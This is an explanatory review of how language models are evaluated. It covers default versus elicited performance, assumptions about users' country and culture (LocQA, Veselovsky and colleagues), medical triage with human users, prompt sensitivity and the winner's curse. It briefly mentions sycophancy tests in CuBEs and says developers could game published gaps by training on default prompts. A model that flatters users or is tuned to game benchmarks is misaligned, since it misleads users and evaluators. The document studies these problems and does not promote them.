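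The position paper contains no experiment that shows how much such differences affect results, but it does identify a practical obstacle to testing models as people use them. Evaluators know much more about some users than others. In WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, 53.7 per cent of the logs are in English and more than 40 per cent of the internet addresses are in Western countries. A test drawn from these logs would be realistic mainly for Western users. Logs also leave out everyone who tried a chatbot, found it unhelpful and stopped using it.

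### When people do the asking

The most striking evidence for this position comes from medicine. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read a description of a medical problem and imagined facing it at home. They then chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and decided the correct answers in advance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use, such as a search engine.

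Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. But people using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group named a relevant condition in 47 per cent of cases, and was about as good as the people using the models at choosing the level of care.

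The transcripts show that information got lost at several points. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message left out part of what the model needed. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Often the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the participant didn't pick it out from the other suggestions. Relevant conditions came up about twice as often in the conversations as in the participants' final answers.

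Bean and colleagues also tried two cheaper substitutes for human participants, medical exam questions and patients simulated by another language model. Neither predicted real people's results well. If that holds in other fields, replacing an explicit prompt with an implicit one brings a test only a little closer to actual use.

The experiment did not measure an elicitation gap in the usual sense, because nobody tried hard to get the best performance from the models when testing them alone. A complete, orderly description of the case was enough to produce the high scores, and users did not provide one. The participants were also acting out a scenario, whereas people with real symptoms might take more care and would be able to answer questions about how they felt. All participants lived in the UK, so the results do not show whether the loss is larger for people elsewhere.

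The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The stakes have since grown. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies.

That figure may depend on an unrealistic test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a partial replication with five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave the models 17 scenarios, both in the original study's exam-style format and as messages like those a patient might write. Accuracy was 63.6 per cent in the exam format and 70.1 per cent with the patient-style messages. Realistic testing can therefore raise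 a score as well as lower it. Both newer tests used written cases instead of human participants, so they do not show how much of the loss that Bean and colleagues found remains with current models.

### Which default?

A model has no single default behavior, which complicates this position. A question sent through an API, the interface that connects a model to other software, may reach the model with almost nothing added. In an app, the same model may also receive a system prompt (instructions from the developer that users don't see), facts stored from earlier chats, and the user's approximate location. Someone in Lyon could get the French emergency number from the app and the American one through the API. LocQA's bare questions are closest to the API case, so its results may overstate how often app users get an answer for the wrong country.

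Evaluators can state exactly which configurations they tested and choose ones that many people use. This makes testing more expensive, and a result can become outdated whenever the developer changes the app. Elicited scores have the same weakness, since they depend on the evaluator's prompts, tools and budget. Bare API tests are also useful, because other companies build products on the API and may pass the model's assumptions on to their customers without noticing.

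A default score can also badly understate the danger of misuse, because someone who wants to misuse a model will not stop at a plain question. Defenders of default testing can accept this and keep their principle, since a realistic test of misuse has to include an attacker's persistence. For accidental harm, the elicited score can understate the danger instead. If a chatbot recognizes a heart attack only when a specialist writes the prompt, its elicited score will make it look safer than it is for a patient at home.

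Users also learn to write better prompts. Someone in Osaka who once got an American answer may add "in Japan" to every later question, and a test based on beginners' prompts would no longer describe what that person gets. But people can learn only from mistakes they notice, and answers for the wrong country are easy to miss. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, participants could keep questioning the chatbot and still did poorly, although they didn't have weeks of practice or feedback on their answers. Evaluators could study learning by collecting prompts from new and experienced users and reporting the scores separately.

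## The case for reporting both scores and the gap between them

Evaluators can report both elicited and default performance. The two scores measure different things, and either can mislead on its own. Benchmarks that name the country can hide the wrong assumptions a model makes by default. Veselovsky and colleagues criticize earlier researchers who used only implicit prompts and concluded, "Don't trust ChatGPT when your question is not in English". They think the warning is accurate but say it wrongly implies that the model lacks the knowledge.

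Their results for Google's Gemma 2 9B show why both numbers matter. On questions with two options, the model chose the one correct for Turkey 56 per cent of the time with implicit prompts and 91 per cent with explicit ones. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. The first number alone suggests that the model knows almost nothing about Turkey, and the second alone suggests that it serves Turkish users well.

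Some newer benchmarks routinely report several scores. *CCBENCH* (2026) tests whether models fit health advice to a person's cultural norms. It asks each question in four ways: alone, after a simulated conversation that hints at the person's norms, after that conversation with an instruction to look for cultural cues step by step, and with the norms stated outright in the prompt. The last version gives an upper bound, and the intermediate ones help locate a failure. If the score rises only when the prompt states the norms, the model probably can't infer them from the hints. If the score already rises with the instruction, the model can infer the norms but doesn't do so by default.

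Official guidance partly supports reporting both scores. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from a network of nine countries and the European Union that develops methods for testing AI. It complements a draft on which NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network advises evaluators to match the statistic to their purpose, such as average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case results for risk. It also says that elicitation need not aim for a model's upper limit. But the network does not ask for both scores in every test, and its guidance does not cover propensity tests such as LocQA.

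### Scores for each group of users

Let *g* be a group of users, such as people in Indonesia who write in Indonesian. Four quantities describe how well a model serves them:

- The default score D(g) is the model's average score over prompts that members of the group really write.
- The elicited score E(g) is its score on the same tasks after a stated amount of elicitation. The evaluator should say who wrote the prompts, in which language, what information they added, how many versions they tried and how many attempts the model had.
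- The gap is E(g) − D(g).
- The difference in gaps between groups *g* and *h* is [E(g) − D(g)] − [E(h) − D(h)]. If it is positive, group *g* loses more than group *h* by asking plainly.

The choice of score can reverse a ranking of models. In this invented example, Americans and Indonesians ask two models about the rules in their own countries, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

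| Model | Users | Default score | Elicited score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | American | 80 | 88 | 8 |
| A | Indonesian | 50 | 86 | 36 |
| B | American | 76 | 80 | 4 |
| B | Indonesian | 68 | 78 | 10 |

If both groups count equally, Model A has the better elicited score, 87 to 79, and Model B has the better default score, 72 to 65. The gap between elicited and default scores differs between the two groups by 28 points for Model A and 6 for Model B. Model A gives better answers about Indonesia when its knowledge is elicited, but an Indonesian who asks plainly gets far better answers from Model B.

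An overall default score can still hide this. If nine users in ten are American, Model A's default average rises to 77 and Model B's to about 75, so Model A now leads on both scores even though nothing has improved for the Indonesian users. Evaluators therefore need to report the scores by group.

The gap isn't enough by itself either. A model that answers 30 per cent of questions correctly however they are phrased has a gap of zero, and a developer could shrink a gap by lowering the elicited score. The gap is still useful for comparing groups that ask different questions. Questions about Indonesian tax rules may be harder than questions about American ones, which would distort a direct comparison of default scores. Each group's gap compares two scores on the same questions, so much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. Some remains, because very easy and very hard questions leave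 little room for a gap.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score a reply that asks which country the user means. Marking it as a failure penalizes a sensible response to an ambiguous question, but giving it full credit ignores the extra message the user has to write.

### Why one prompt is a poor sample

The default score is an average over many prompts, but most benchmarks use a single set of instructions for each task. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested this practice on 20 models and 39 tasks, mostly with well over a hundred paraphrases of each instruction. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's accuracy by 28 percentage points on average and raised the accuracy of a larger version of that model by 46.

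One proposal is to report different summaries for different readers. A company that builds a model into a product can fix the instructions in advance, so it wants to know the model's highest score across all wordings. The developer of a new model should report the average. In a rhyming task, a 7-billion-parameter version of the Falcon model had a maximum of 74 per cent and an average of 17 per cent. A product team could hope for a score near 74 per cent, while someone who typed whatever came to mind could expect about 17 per cent.

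Mizrahi and colleagues also proposed a combined score, which multiplies the maximum by one minus the difference between the maximum and the average. For Falcon that is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. A model that scored 32 per cent under every wording would get the same combined score, so readers need both the maximum and the average to tell the two models apart.

Running every question with every prompt wording takes a lot of computation. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this with a technique from educational testing. Its method, PromptEval, runs only a small sample of the prompt-question pairs and estimates the results for the rest. In its simplest form, it gives each prompt *i* a helpfulness θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty βⱼ, and estimates the chance of a correct answer as 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)). On MMLU, a widely used set of exam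 questions, it accurately estimated how scores varied over 100 prompts using only as much computation as two ordinary runs.

They interpret the 95th percentile of those scores as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, the median as typical performance, and the 5th percentile as the low end for someone unfamiliar with prompting. This puts default and elicited performance on a single scale. But the evaluator supplies the prompts, so real beginners' prompts might not score near the bottom. The simplest form also has no term for a wording that suits one question and not another, which was the main source of variation in Sadrieh's experiments.

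*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) looks at each question separately and defines its accessibility *a* as the share of equivalent wordings that the model answers correctly. The probability that at least one of *k* random wordings gets a correct answer is 1 − (1 − a)^k, and the probability that all of them do is a^k. Averaging these probabilities over all questions gives versions of best-case and reliable accuracy for a fixed number of wordings.

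Suppose one model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly under every wording and the rest under none, while another answers every question correctly under 60 per cent of wordings. Both average 60 per cent. If each question is asked in five randomly chosen wordings, the first model gets all five right on 60 per cent of questions and none right on the rest. The second gets at least one right on 99 per cent of questions but all five on only 8 per cent. Someone who can recognize a correct answer and try again should prefer the second model. Someone who asks once and can't check the answer has the same chance of a correct answer with either, but with the first model, everyone who asks the same question gets an equally good answer, however they word it.

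Real models differ in this way too. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose averages were within 2 points of each other, and in 53 per cent of the pairs the two five-wording scores ranked the models in opposite orders. They also compared five wordings with five attempts at a single wording. In 11 of 12 settings, varying the wording made at least one success significantly more likely and five successes significantly less likely. Evaluators who only repeat the same prompt therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do and overestimate how dependable it is.

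The average over wordings is the score to expect from a prompt drawn at random from those tested. The minimum is the score with the least favorable wording, which matters when a wrong answer has serious consequences. The maximum is the score someone could get if they had time to find the best wording and a way to recognize it. Both extremes depend on how many prompts the evaluator tried, since adding more can only raise the maximum and lower the minimum.

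### Why the best score is too high

Luck also inflates the maximum. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and each prompt would get 60 per cent right over an unlimited supply of such questions. On 100 questions, chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is 60 + 1.87 × 4.9, or about 69 per cent. An evaluator who subtracts the average score from the best one will therefore report a gap of about 9 points on average, even though no prompt is better than any other.

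Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The evaluator can correct it by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another, as METR's procedure does. The winning prompt's luck on the first 100 questions does not carry over, so its expected score on 100 new ones is 60 per cent. The new score can still vary by about 5 points in either direction, but it has no upward bias. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) stresses that the evaluator's choice of prompt is enough to cause the bias, even though the model learns nothing from the questions.

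In practice, all the prompts are tested on the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones, which makes the inflation smaller. If the correlation between any two prompts' scores were 0.75, the 9-point inflation would fall by half. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts and keep the best version. When these systems used 8 to 256 questions to choose the best version, the inflation was about as large as a simple model of random noise predicts.

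Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for better prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. The usual method, which reports the best prompt's score on the same questions used to choose it, gave results 1 to 3 points above their reference value on average. Part of that difference is not bias, because the reference blends the shortlisted prompts instead of using only the best one. But even small errors can change a conclusion. For law questions with randomly searched prompts, the usual method agreed with the reference about whether tuning beat the default prompt in only 15 of 44 comparisons, while their own method agreed in 42. Their method repeatedly splits the questions in two, uses one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results.

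NAAIMES calls the failure to separate the questions used for tuning from those used for the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. On a 500-question benchmark, that leaves only 100 to 150 questions for the final score, so avoiding the bias of scoring on tuning questions makes the result noisier.

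### Telling the judge who is asking

The right answer to many questions depends on who is asking. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants may satisfy a healthy adult but be unacceptable to someone with high blood pressure. When evaluators don't know who asked, they have to guess or judge the answer by things such as style.

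Their method adds the missing circumstances as follow-up questions and answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". They had language models write these for 1,881 vague queries from existing test sets. People who checked a sample found about 76 per cent of the follow-up questions important and about 90 per cent of the sets of possible answers realistic. The researchers compared pairs of models in three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the judges received the added circumstances. In the second, only the judges received them, which tests how well a default answer happens to suit a particular person. In the third, the models received them too, which tests how well the models adapt their answers to that person.

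Giving the models the user's circumstances reversed their ranking. Human judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49 per cent to 40 when neither the judges nor the models had this information, and by 51 to 41 when only the judges had it. When the models had it too, the judges preferred GPT-4o by 53 to 33. Gemini's default answers were somewhat more popular, but GPT-4o made better use of the extra information. The exact margins are uncertain because they come from 100 queries.

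Malaviya and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's default answers would be to different kinds of people. The ratings were higher for people from Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. When people rated a smaller set of answers, their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. The finding about culture therefore has moderate support, and the one about income has little. The researchers say that firmer conclusions would need stronger agreement.

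A judge given a user's location may still misjudge what that user would want. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) added cultural context to tests of behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Across 13 models, the added context changed how often the behaviours appeared. Labels from people in 12 cultures also varied in ways that a single standard would not capture.

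When people from each group rate the answers, differences in how they use the scale can distort the gap. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters favoured the middle of a satisfaction scale while Americans readily gave high scores. If one group's ratings cluster in the middle, the gap between its default and elicited scores will look smaller than it is.

### Cost, real prompts and gaming

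A difference in gaps combines four measured scores, each with its own random error. If every score is about 70 per cent and comes from a separate set of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so Model B's 6-point difference in the invented example could not be distinguished from zero. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 2,100 questions for each score. Using the same questions for a group's default and elicited scores usually reduces the number needed, but testing many groups still takes many questions.

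Elicitation may not have to be expensive. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports that better-structured prompts raised scores by 6 per cent on average and changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. Telling the model to reason step by step gave the most improvement for its cost, and more elaborate automatic tuning added little. Evaluators could therefore start with a cheap, standard method and save more expensive ones for the results that matter most.

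Finding the prompts that people really write is harder. Logs of real conversations come mostly from Western users, and Oh and colleagues note that people from different cultures also talk to chatbots about different things. Many researchers write the prompts themselves. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services without naming a country. They warn readers not to treat these prompts as a representative sample of real requests for help.

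Paraphrases written by a language model are easy to produce but may be tidier than what people type. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in accuracy that each kind of change caused. Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.4 points on average with paraphrases by GPT-4o, but up to 6.5 with typing errors and odd spacing. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points with paraphrases and 9.3 with typing errors and odd spacing. The researchers suggest that a paraphrasing model may make questions easier by standardizing the language. A default score based on clean paraphrases could therefore be too high for people who type quickly or make mistakes in a second language.

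Freedom to choose the prompts also makes a ranking easy to manipulate. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. By choosing from about 40 prompts for each task, someone could put any of the six in first place, including those that ranked last with the standard prompt. Fixing the prompts in advance and averaging the scores over them removes most of this freedom.

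Publishing the gap also gives developers an incentive to keep it small, which they can do by putting little effort into elicitation or by training their models on the published default prompts. Outside evaluators can make both harder by doing the elicitation themselves and keeping some prompts private.

### Elicitation that favours English

Even an honest evaluator may not elicit equally well in every language. The prompt-tuning experiments above relied mainly on English benchmarks, and *One prompt is not enough* notes that phrasing conventions and translation errors may make results even more sensitive to the prompt in other languages. AISI finds that methods carry over poorly between models. If they carry over as poorly between languages, a prompt tuned in English may work less well after translation into Indonesian.

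In the invented example, a team that tuned its Indonesian prompts carelessly might raise Model A's score to only 60 per cent instead of 86. The gap would be 10 points, the same as Model B's, and readers would conclude that Model A knows little about Indonesia. The unfairness would not show up in the report because the evaluators had tuned the Indonesian prompts less carefully than those in the other language.

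Running the elicited prompts in English avoids this but changes what the gap means. Veselovsky and colleagues calculated their main gap by comparing explicit prompts in English with implicit prompts in the local language, so it combines the effects of naming the country and switching to English. Someone who writes only Bengali can name a country but can't switch to English. The experiment also included explicit prompts in the local languages, which give a better estimate of what such a person could gain.

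The design of *The Masked Advantage* (2026) can help separate these effects. It tests 79 models in 14 languages, with questions in both the original language and English translation, and includes questions that depend on culture and questions that don't. If a model does badly in a language on both kinds, the language itself is probably the obstacle, but if it does badly only on the cultural ones, the problem is more likely to be its knowledge of the place or how it retrieves that knowledge.

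Evaluators can make the comparison fairer by having fluent speakers write the prompts in each language and giving every language the same number of candidate prompts and held-out questions. The same effort may still bring out less of what the model knows in a language for which people have developed fewer prompting techniques. A small gap in Indonesian could mean that plain questions already get nearly everything the model knows, or that nobody has yet found a prompt that gets more.

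## How often models assume the wrong country or culture

Estimates of the localization gap range from about 6 to 68 percentage points. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the gap is tested. The same model can show a much smaller gap when it picks between two answers than when it writes its own, and one widely used measure counts an American answer as bias even if the response also includes the correct local answer.

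### Choosing between two answers

Veselovsky and colleagues tested seven models in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali on nearly 12,000 questions. Each question had two answers to choose from, one of them usually American. In two sets of questions, the model had to guess which of two first names the user was more likely to have or which of two cities they probably lived in. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a third set about local food, drink, traditions and laws. The researchers took the fourth from CulturalBench and removed the country names. They asked the questions in English and in the local language, each time with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

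Their main measure is the score in English with that sentence minus the score in the local language without it. This gap was above 10 points for most models and languages. It was 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion version, and 37 for the smaller Llama 3.1 and 20 for the larger.

The largest gap was 68 points, for Aya-8b, a small model built for multilingual use, in Bengali. Since scores can't exceed 100 per cent, Aya-8b got at most 32 per cent right when the prompt didn't name the country, while guessing would have got 50 per cent. It must therefore have favoured the wrong option or failed to give a usable answer. Depending on the set, it gave no usable answer to 11 to 18 per cent of the questions without context.

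When it wasn't told the country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 per cent of the questions about cities and 32 per cent of those about names, though it refused somewhat less often in the local language. Refusing to guess where a stranger lives is sensible, so scoring refusals as failures makes the gap look bigger than it is.

### What naming the country adds

The main figure also includes the effect of switching to English. A breakdown for Gemma 2 9B comes closer to isolating the effect of naming the country. It gives the percentage of answers that fit each country, both with two options and with five, one from each country.

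| Country | Two options, not named | Two options, named | Five options, not named | Five options, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 88.3 | 41.8 | 86.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 89.5 | 23.3 | 86.0 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 85.8 | 28.6 | 91.4 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 91.3 | 28.5 | 84.1 |
| United States | 59.9 | 89.5 | 21.9 | 84.8 |

The paper doesn't say which language the prompts naming the other four countries were in. For the United States, the prompts were in English whether or not they named the country, yet the gap between the two scores was about 30 points, as large as the French gap. This is surprising because a model that assumed every user was American would do well on American questions either way. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect that the gap arises because people everywhere use English. The model may also have had no firm assumption about the user's country. The researchers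 asked each two-option question twice with the options swapped, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50. Under either explanation, the results look more like a failure to use the language as a clue than an assumption that the user lives in America.

The gap also depends on the topic. For the same model, naming the country raised the score from 42.6 to 100 per cent on questions about cities, but only from 75.2 to 86 per cent on CulturalBench. A model told that someone lives in Turkey has practically been told whether they live in Chicago or Istanbul, so the 11-point gap on CulturalBench is probably a better guide to ordinary questions about customs, at least when the model can choose from a list.

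*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) holds the language fixed by using only English prompts. It covers 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party, and the model has to advise the host, who in Indonesia would normally open it later. When the models wrote their own advice, adding a line that named the country raised the share of replies that fit the local custom by 14.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 22.8 for Gemma 3 12B and 22.6 for Qwen 3.5 27B. When they chose between two options, the gains were only 5.7, 5.9 and 11.4 points. The options probably cue a custom that the model would not otherwise have mentioned, so multiple-choice tests can hide much of the difference that naming the country makes.

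When a question didn't name a country, the three models' advice fit customs in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than customs elsewhere. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points. Naming the United States also changed the models' internal activity less than naming any other country, which fits this pattern. Assuming an English-speaking country is a more reasonable mistake when the question is in English than when it is in Turkish. But many people in countries such as India and Nigeria write to chatbots in English, and they gain the most from saying where they are.

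### How LocQA measures American answers

Mor-Lan and colleagues asked 32 models LocQA's 44 open-ended questions and compared the replies with the correct answers for 49 locales. Another language model identified which countries' answers each reply presented as correct.

The researchers measure bias towards the United States by subtracting an expected share from an observed share. The observed share is the proportion of questions for which the reply includes the American answer. The expected share corrects for the fact that some countries have the same answer as the United States. It is the proportion of the language's countries that share the American answer, averaged across questions.

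Suppose that people spoke Spanish only in Spain and Mexico, and that a model answered four questions in Spanish as follows.

| Question | Spain | Mexico | United States | Model's reply | American answer included | Share of countries with that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | 112 | 911 | 911 | 911 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drinking age | 18 | 18 | 21 | 18 in Spain and Mexico, 21 in the US | 1 | 0 |
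| Currency | Euro | Peso | Dollar | Euro in Spain, peso in Mexico | 0 | 0 |
| Calling code | +34 | +52 | +1 | +34 | 0 | 0 |

The observed share is 2/4, or 0.5. The expected share is 0.5/4, or 0.125, so the bias is 0.375. In the real test, the researchers calculate the bias for each of the 11 languages other than English and average the results, so that Spanish, with 20 countries, doesn't dominate. American answers appeared in 50 per cent of the models' outputs against an expected 26 per cent, an average bias of 0.24. The bias of individual models ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

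The expected share assumes one answer per reply, which can make the score misleading. In the toy example, a model that always gave the answers for Spain, Mexico and the United States would score 0.875, although every user would find the right answer in the reply. A model that never answered would score −0.125 and look unbiased. In the experiment, 18.2 per cent of replies contained no answer that the judge could match to a country, and models that answered more often tended to get higher bias scores. Counting only replies with a usable answer left the ranking of models largely unchanged.

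What kind of American answer a user gets is therefore more informative than the total. Mor-Lan and colleagues sort them as follows:

- Erasure, in 6.5 per cent of replies, means that the American answer replaces the local one, as when a question in French about the constitution got the date of the American constitution.
- Selection, in 8.7 per cent, means that the model prefers an answer that is right in the United States and in some of the language's countries but wrong in others. An example is 911 as the emergency number in Spanish.
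- Intrusion, in 17.5 per cent, means that the model adds the American answer to a correct local one. Asked in Korean for "my" international calling code, one model listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan.

In most of the other cases, the American answer was also the local one. Adding an American answer is a much smaller fault than replacing the local one. It makes the reply longer and a little odd, but a reader in Seoul can still pick out the Korean code. Erasure leaves the reader with nothing usable, while selection does this only to readers in the wrong country. By this count, the American answer would mislead the user in between 6.5 and 15 per cent of replies, depending on where users live, which is a real problem but a smaller one than the 24-point excess.

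The bias was strongest, at 0.30, for questions about government and infrastructure, such as the national currency or the shape of a stop sign. It was 0.05 for questions classed as law, but LocQA has only three of those.

### Smaller countries with a shared language

A Bolivian who asks a question in Spanish may get the Mexican answer, and a measure of American bias would not detect this error. LocQA therefore has a second measure, which is a country's share of the models' answers divided by its share of the correct answers in the dataset. A ratio above 1 means that models favour the country. In Spanish, models favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and in English, the United States over Australia, New Zealand and South Africa.

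The ratio rises slowly with the number of people in a country who speak the language, by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in speakers. The number of speakers explains about 41 per cent of the variation between countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo still has a low ratio, even though it has tens of millions of French speakers. The amount of text each country has put online may explain some of the remaining variation, though the study did not test this.

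Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning. They gave both versions three solved examples unrelated to any country, so that the untuned models would know what form of answer to give. The tuned versions treated countries that share a language more evenly, but in every model family they were more biased towards the United States. The increase in American bias had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in the number of answers per reply. Longer lists of answers could still help a Bolivian user if they now include Bolivia.

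### Public rules in English and Chinese

Models largely stop defaulting to the United States when prompted in Chinese. Wang and Suresh gave their 60 prompts about public rules, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", in English and Mandarin to seven models, four from American companies and three from Chinese ones. They ran each prompt once with no added instructions, once with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and once with an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 replies, and a bilingual annotator labelled each one by the country whose rules it mainly described. A second person relabelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83 per cent.

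When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5 per cent of replies to English prompts described American rules. For Chinese prompts, 53.3 per cent of replies described China's rules and only about 2 per cent described American ones. All seven models showed the same tendency, whichever country they came from.

Forcing a model to give a single answer shows which country it puts first, but exaggerates how often users would get only that country's rules. With no added instructions, the American-made models described American rules in 29 per cent of their replies to English prompts. Most of their other replies compared several countries or kept to general principles. When prompted in Chinese, the American-made models described China's rules in 43 per cent of replies, and the Chinese-made models did so in 62 per cent. The prompts may have encouraged general replies, because they read more like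 encyclopedia headings than questions from someone with a problem.

A model that applies China's rules to a question written in Chinese serves a user in Beijing well but misleads a Chinese speaker in Toronto. Giving American rules to a Canadian who writes in English is the same kind of mistake, and Wang and Suresh cite a trade report in which Canadian accountants described correcting AI tax advice based on American rules. Whether a model should infer a user's country from their language at all is partly a design question.

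### Questions that people really asked

All of these rates come from questions that researchers wrote or selected to depend on the country, but many questions in ordinary use don't. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 requests for information from real chatbot conversations, all in English, and tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on them. A reply failed if it relied on American laws, institutions or norms when nothing in the request pointed to a country. This happened 9.1 per cent of the time without web search and 13.1 per cent with it, though the Gemini model did better with search.

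It is hard to estimate from this figure how many people were misled. The collection includes requests such as "Foods high in protein", for which the country hardly matters, so the rate is probably higher among questions that do depend on it. The model that judged the replies also missed about a quarter of the failures that people found in a hand-labelled sample. But some of the people asking were surely American, and for them the reply was fine.

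Real conversations also contain clues, and a model may recognize a clue without acting on it. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested this with units of measurement. They wrote conversations in which a user from one of ten countries eventually asks about a measurement, such as the temperature shown in a picture. With a single clue, such as a purchase from the French shop Fnac, the best models identified the user's country about 80 per cent of the time when asked. With two clues, they identified it almost perfectly, but their choice of units improved much more slowly and was still often wrong.

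With no clues about where the user was from, most models that guessed a country guessed the United States, and one version of Qwen did so 94 per cent of the time. Yet the models mostly gave measurements in metric units, which Americans seldom use. A model's guess about the user's country can evidently differ from the assumptions behind its answers, so asking it to name the country may not predict how it will reply.

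Medical advice gives another reason to doubt that models always assume America. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports how often a model recommended going to an emergency room, with and without a sentence placing the user in the United States. Adding the sentence raised the rate from 20 to 97 per cent in Chinese, from 13 to 70 per cent in Spanish and from 0 to 47 per cent in Japanese. If the model had already assumed these users were in America, the sentence should have changed little. In English the rate rose from 30 to 40 per cent, which could be chance, since each figure came from only 30 replies. The sentence must also do more than tell the model where the user is, or the Chinese and English rates would have ended up closer together.

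### Values in Indonesian

Values are harder to score than facts such as emergency numbers, and the evidence on them is thinner. Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist at the University of Puget Sound, became interested in the problem after a friend in Indonesia asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, about a family dispute. The reply was fluent, but it told him to put his own preferences first and to consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. Barkin thought this advice fit American assumptions better than Indonesian ones, which give more weight to consensus and family harmony.

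Barkin then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in both languages about concepts that are hard to translate, and describes the results in Asia Times. One concept was *malu*, which dictionaries translate as shame or embarrassment. Anthropologists describe it as more social, an awareness of one's place among other people. Someone might feel *malu* after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or because a relative has behaved badly. The models mentioned this social side when Barkin asked for a definition, but all three treated *malu* as a private feeling when a question described a situation and merely used the word. One reply suggested managing it through self-reflection and building confidence.

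This resembles the pumpkin example, because the models could state what the word means in Indonesia but didn't use that meaning when they gave advice. The study is small, however, and Barkin's account doesn't give the number of questions or replies, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Judging the replies also takes interpretation, since an Indonesian counsellor might well suggest building confidence too, and Indonesians don't all share one view of family life.

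A larger study, *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male When Generating* (2026), found a similar split between eight models' answers to direct questions about a country and the media content they generated for it. Portrayals in the generated content shifted towards men in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili, most of all in Hindi. Testing with English prompts that named the country understated the problem. But the same shift appeared in American English, so not all of it comes from applying one culture's habits to another.

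On questions about values, models may answer poorly even when the prompt names the country. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), GPT-5 estimated how people in a named society would rate the appropriateness of everyday behaviour. For a typical situation, the correlation across societies between its estimates and the real average ratings was only 0.28. If a model does this poorly when the country is named, a small localization gap would not mean that it serves users well.

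### Whether the problem shrinks as models improve

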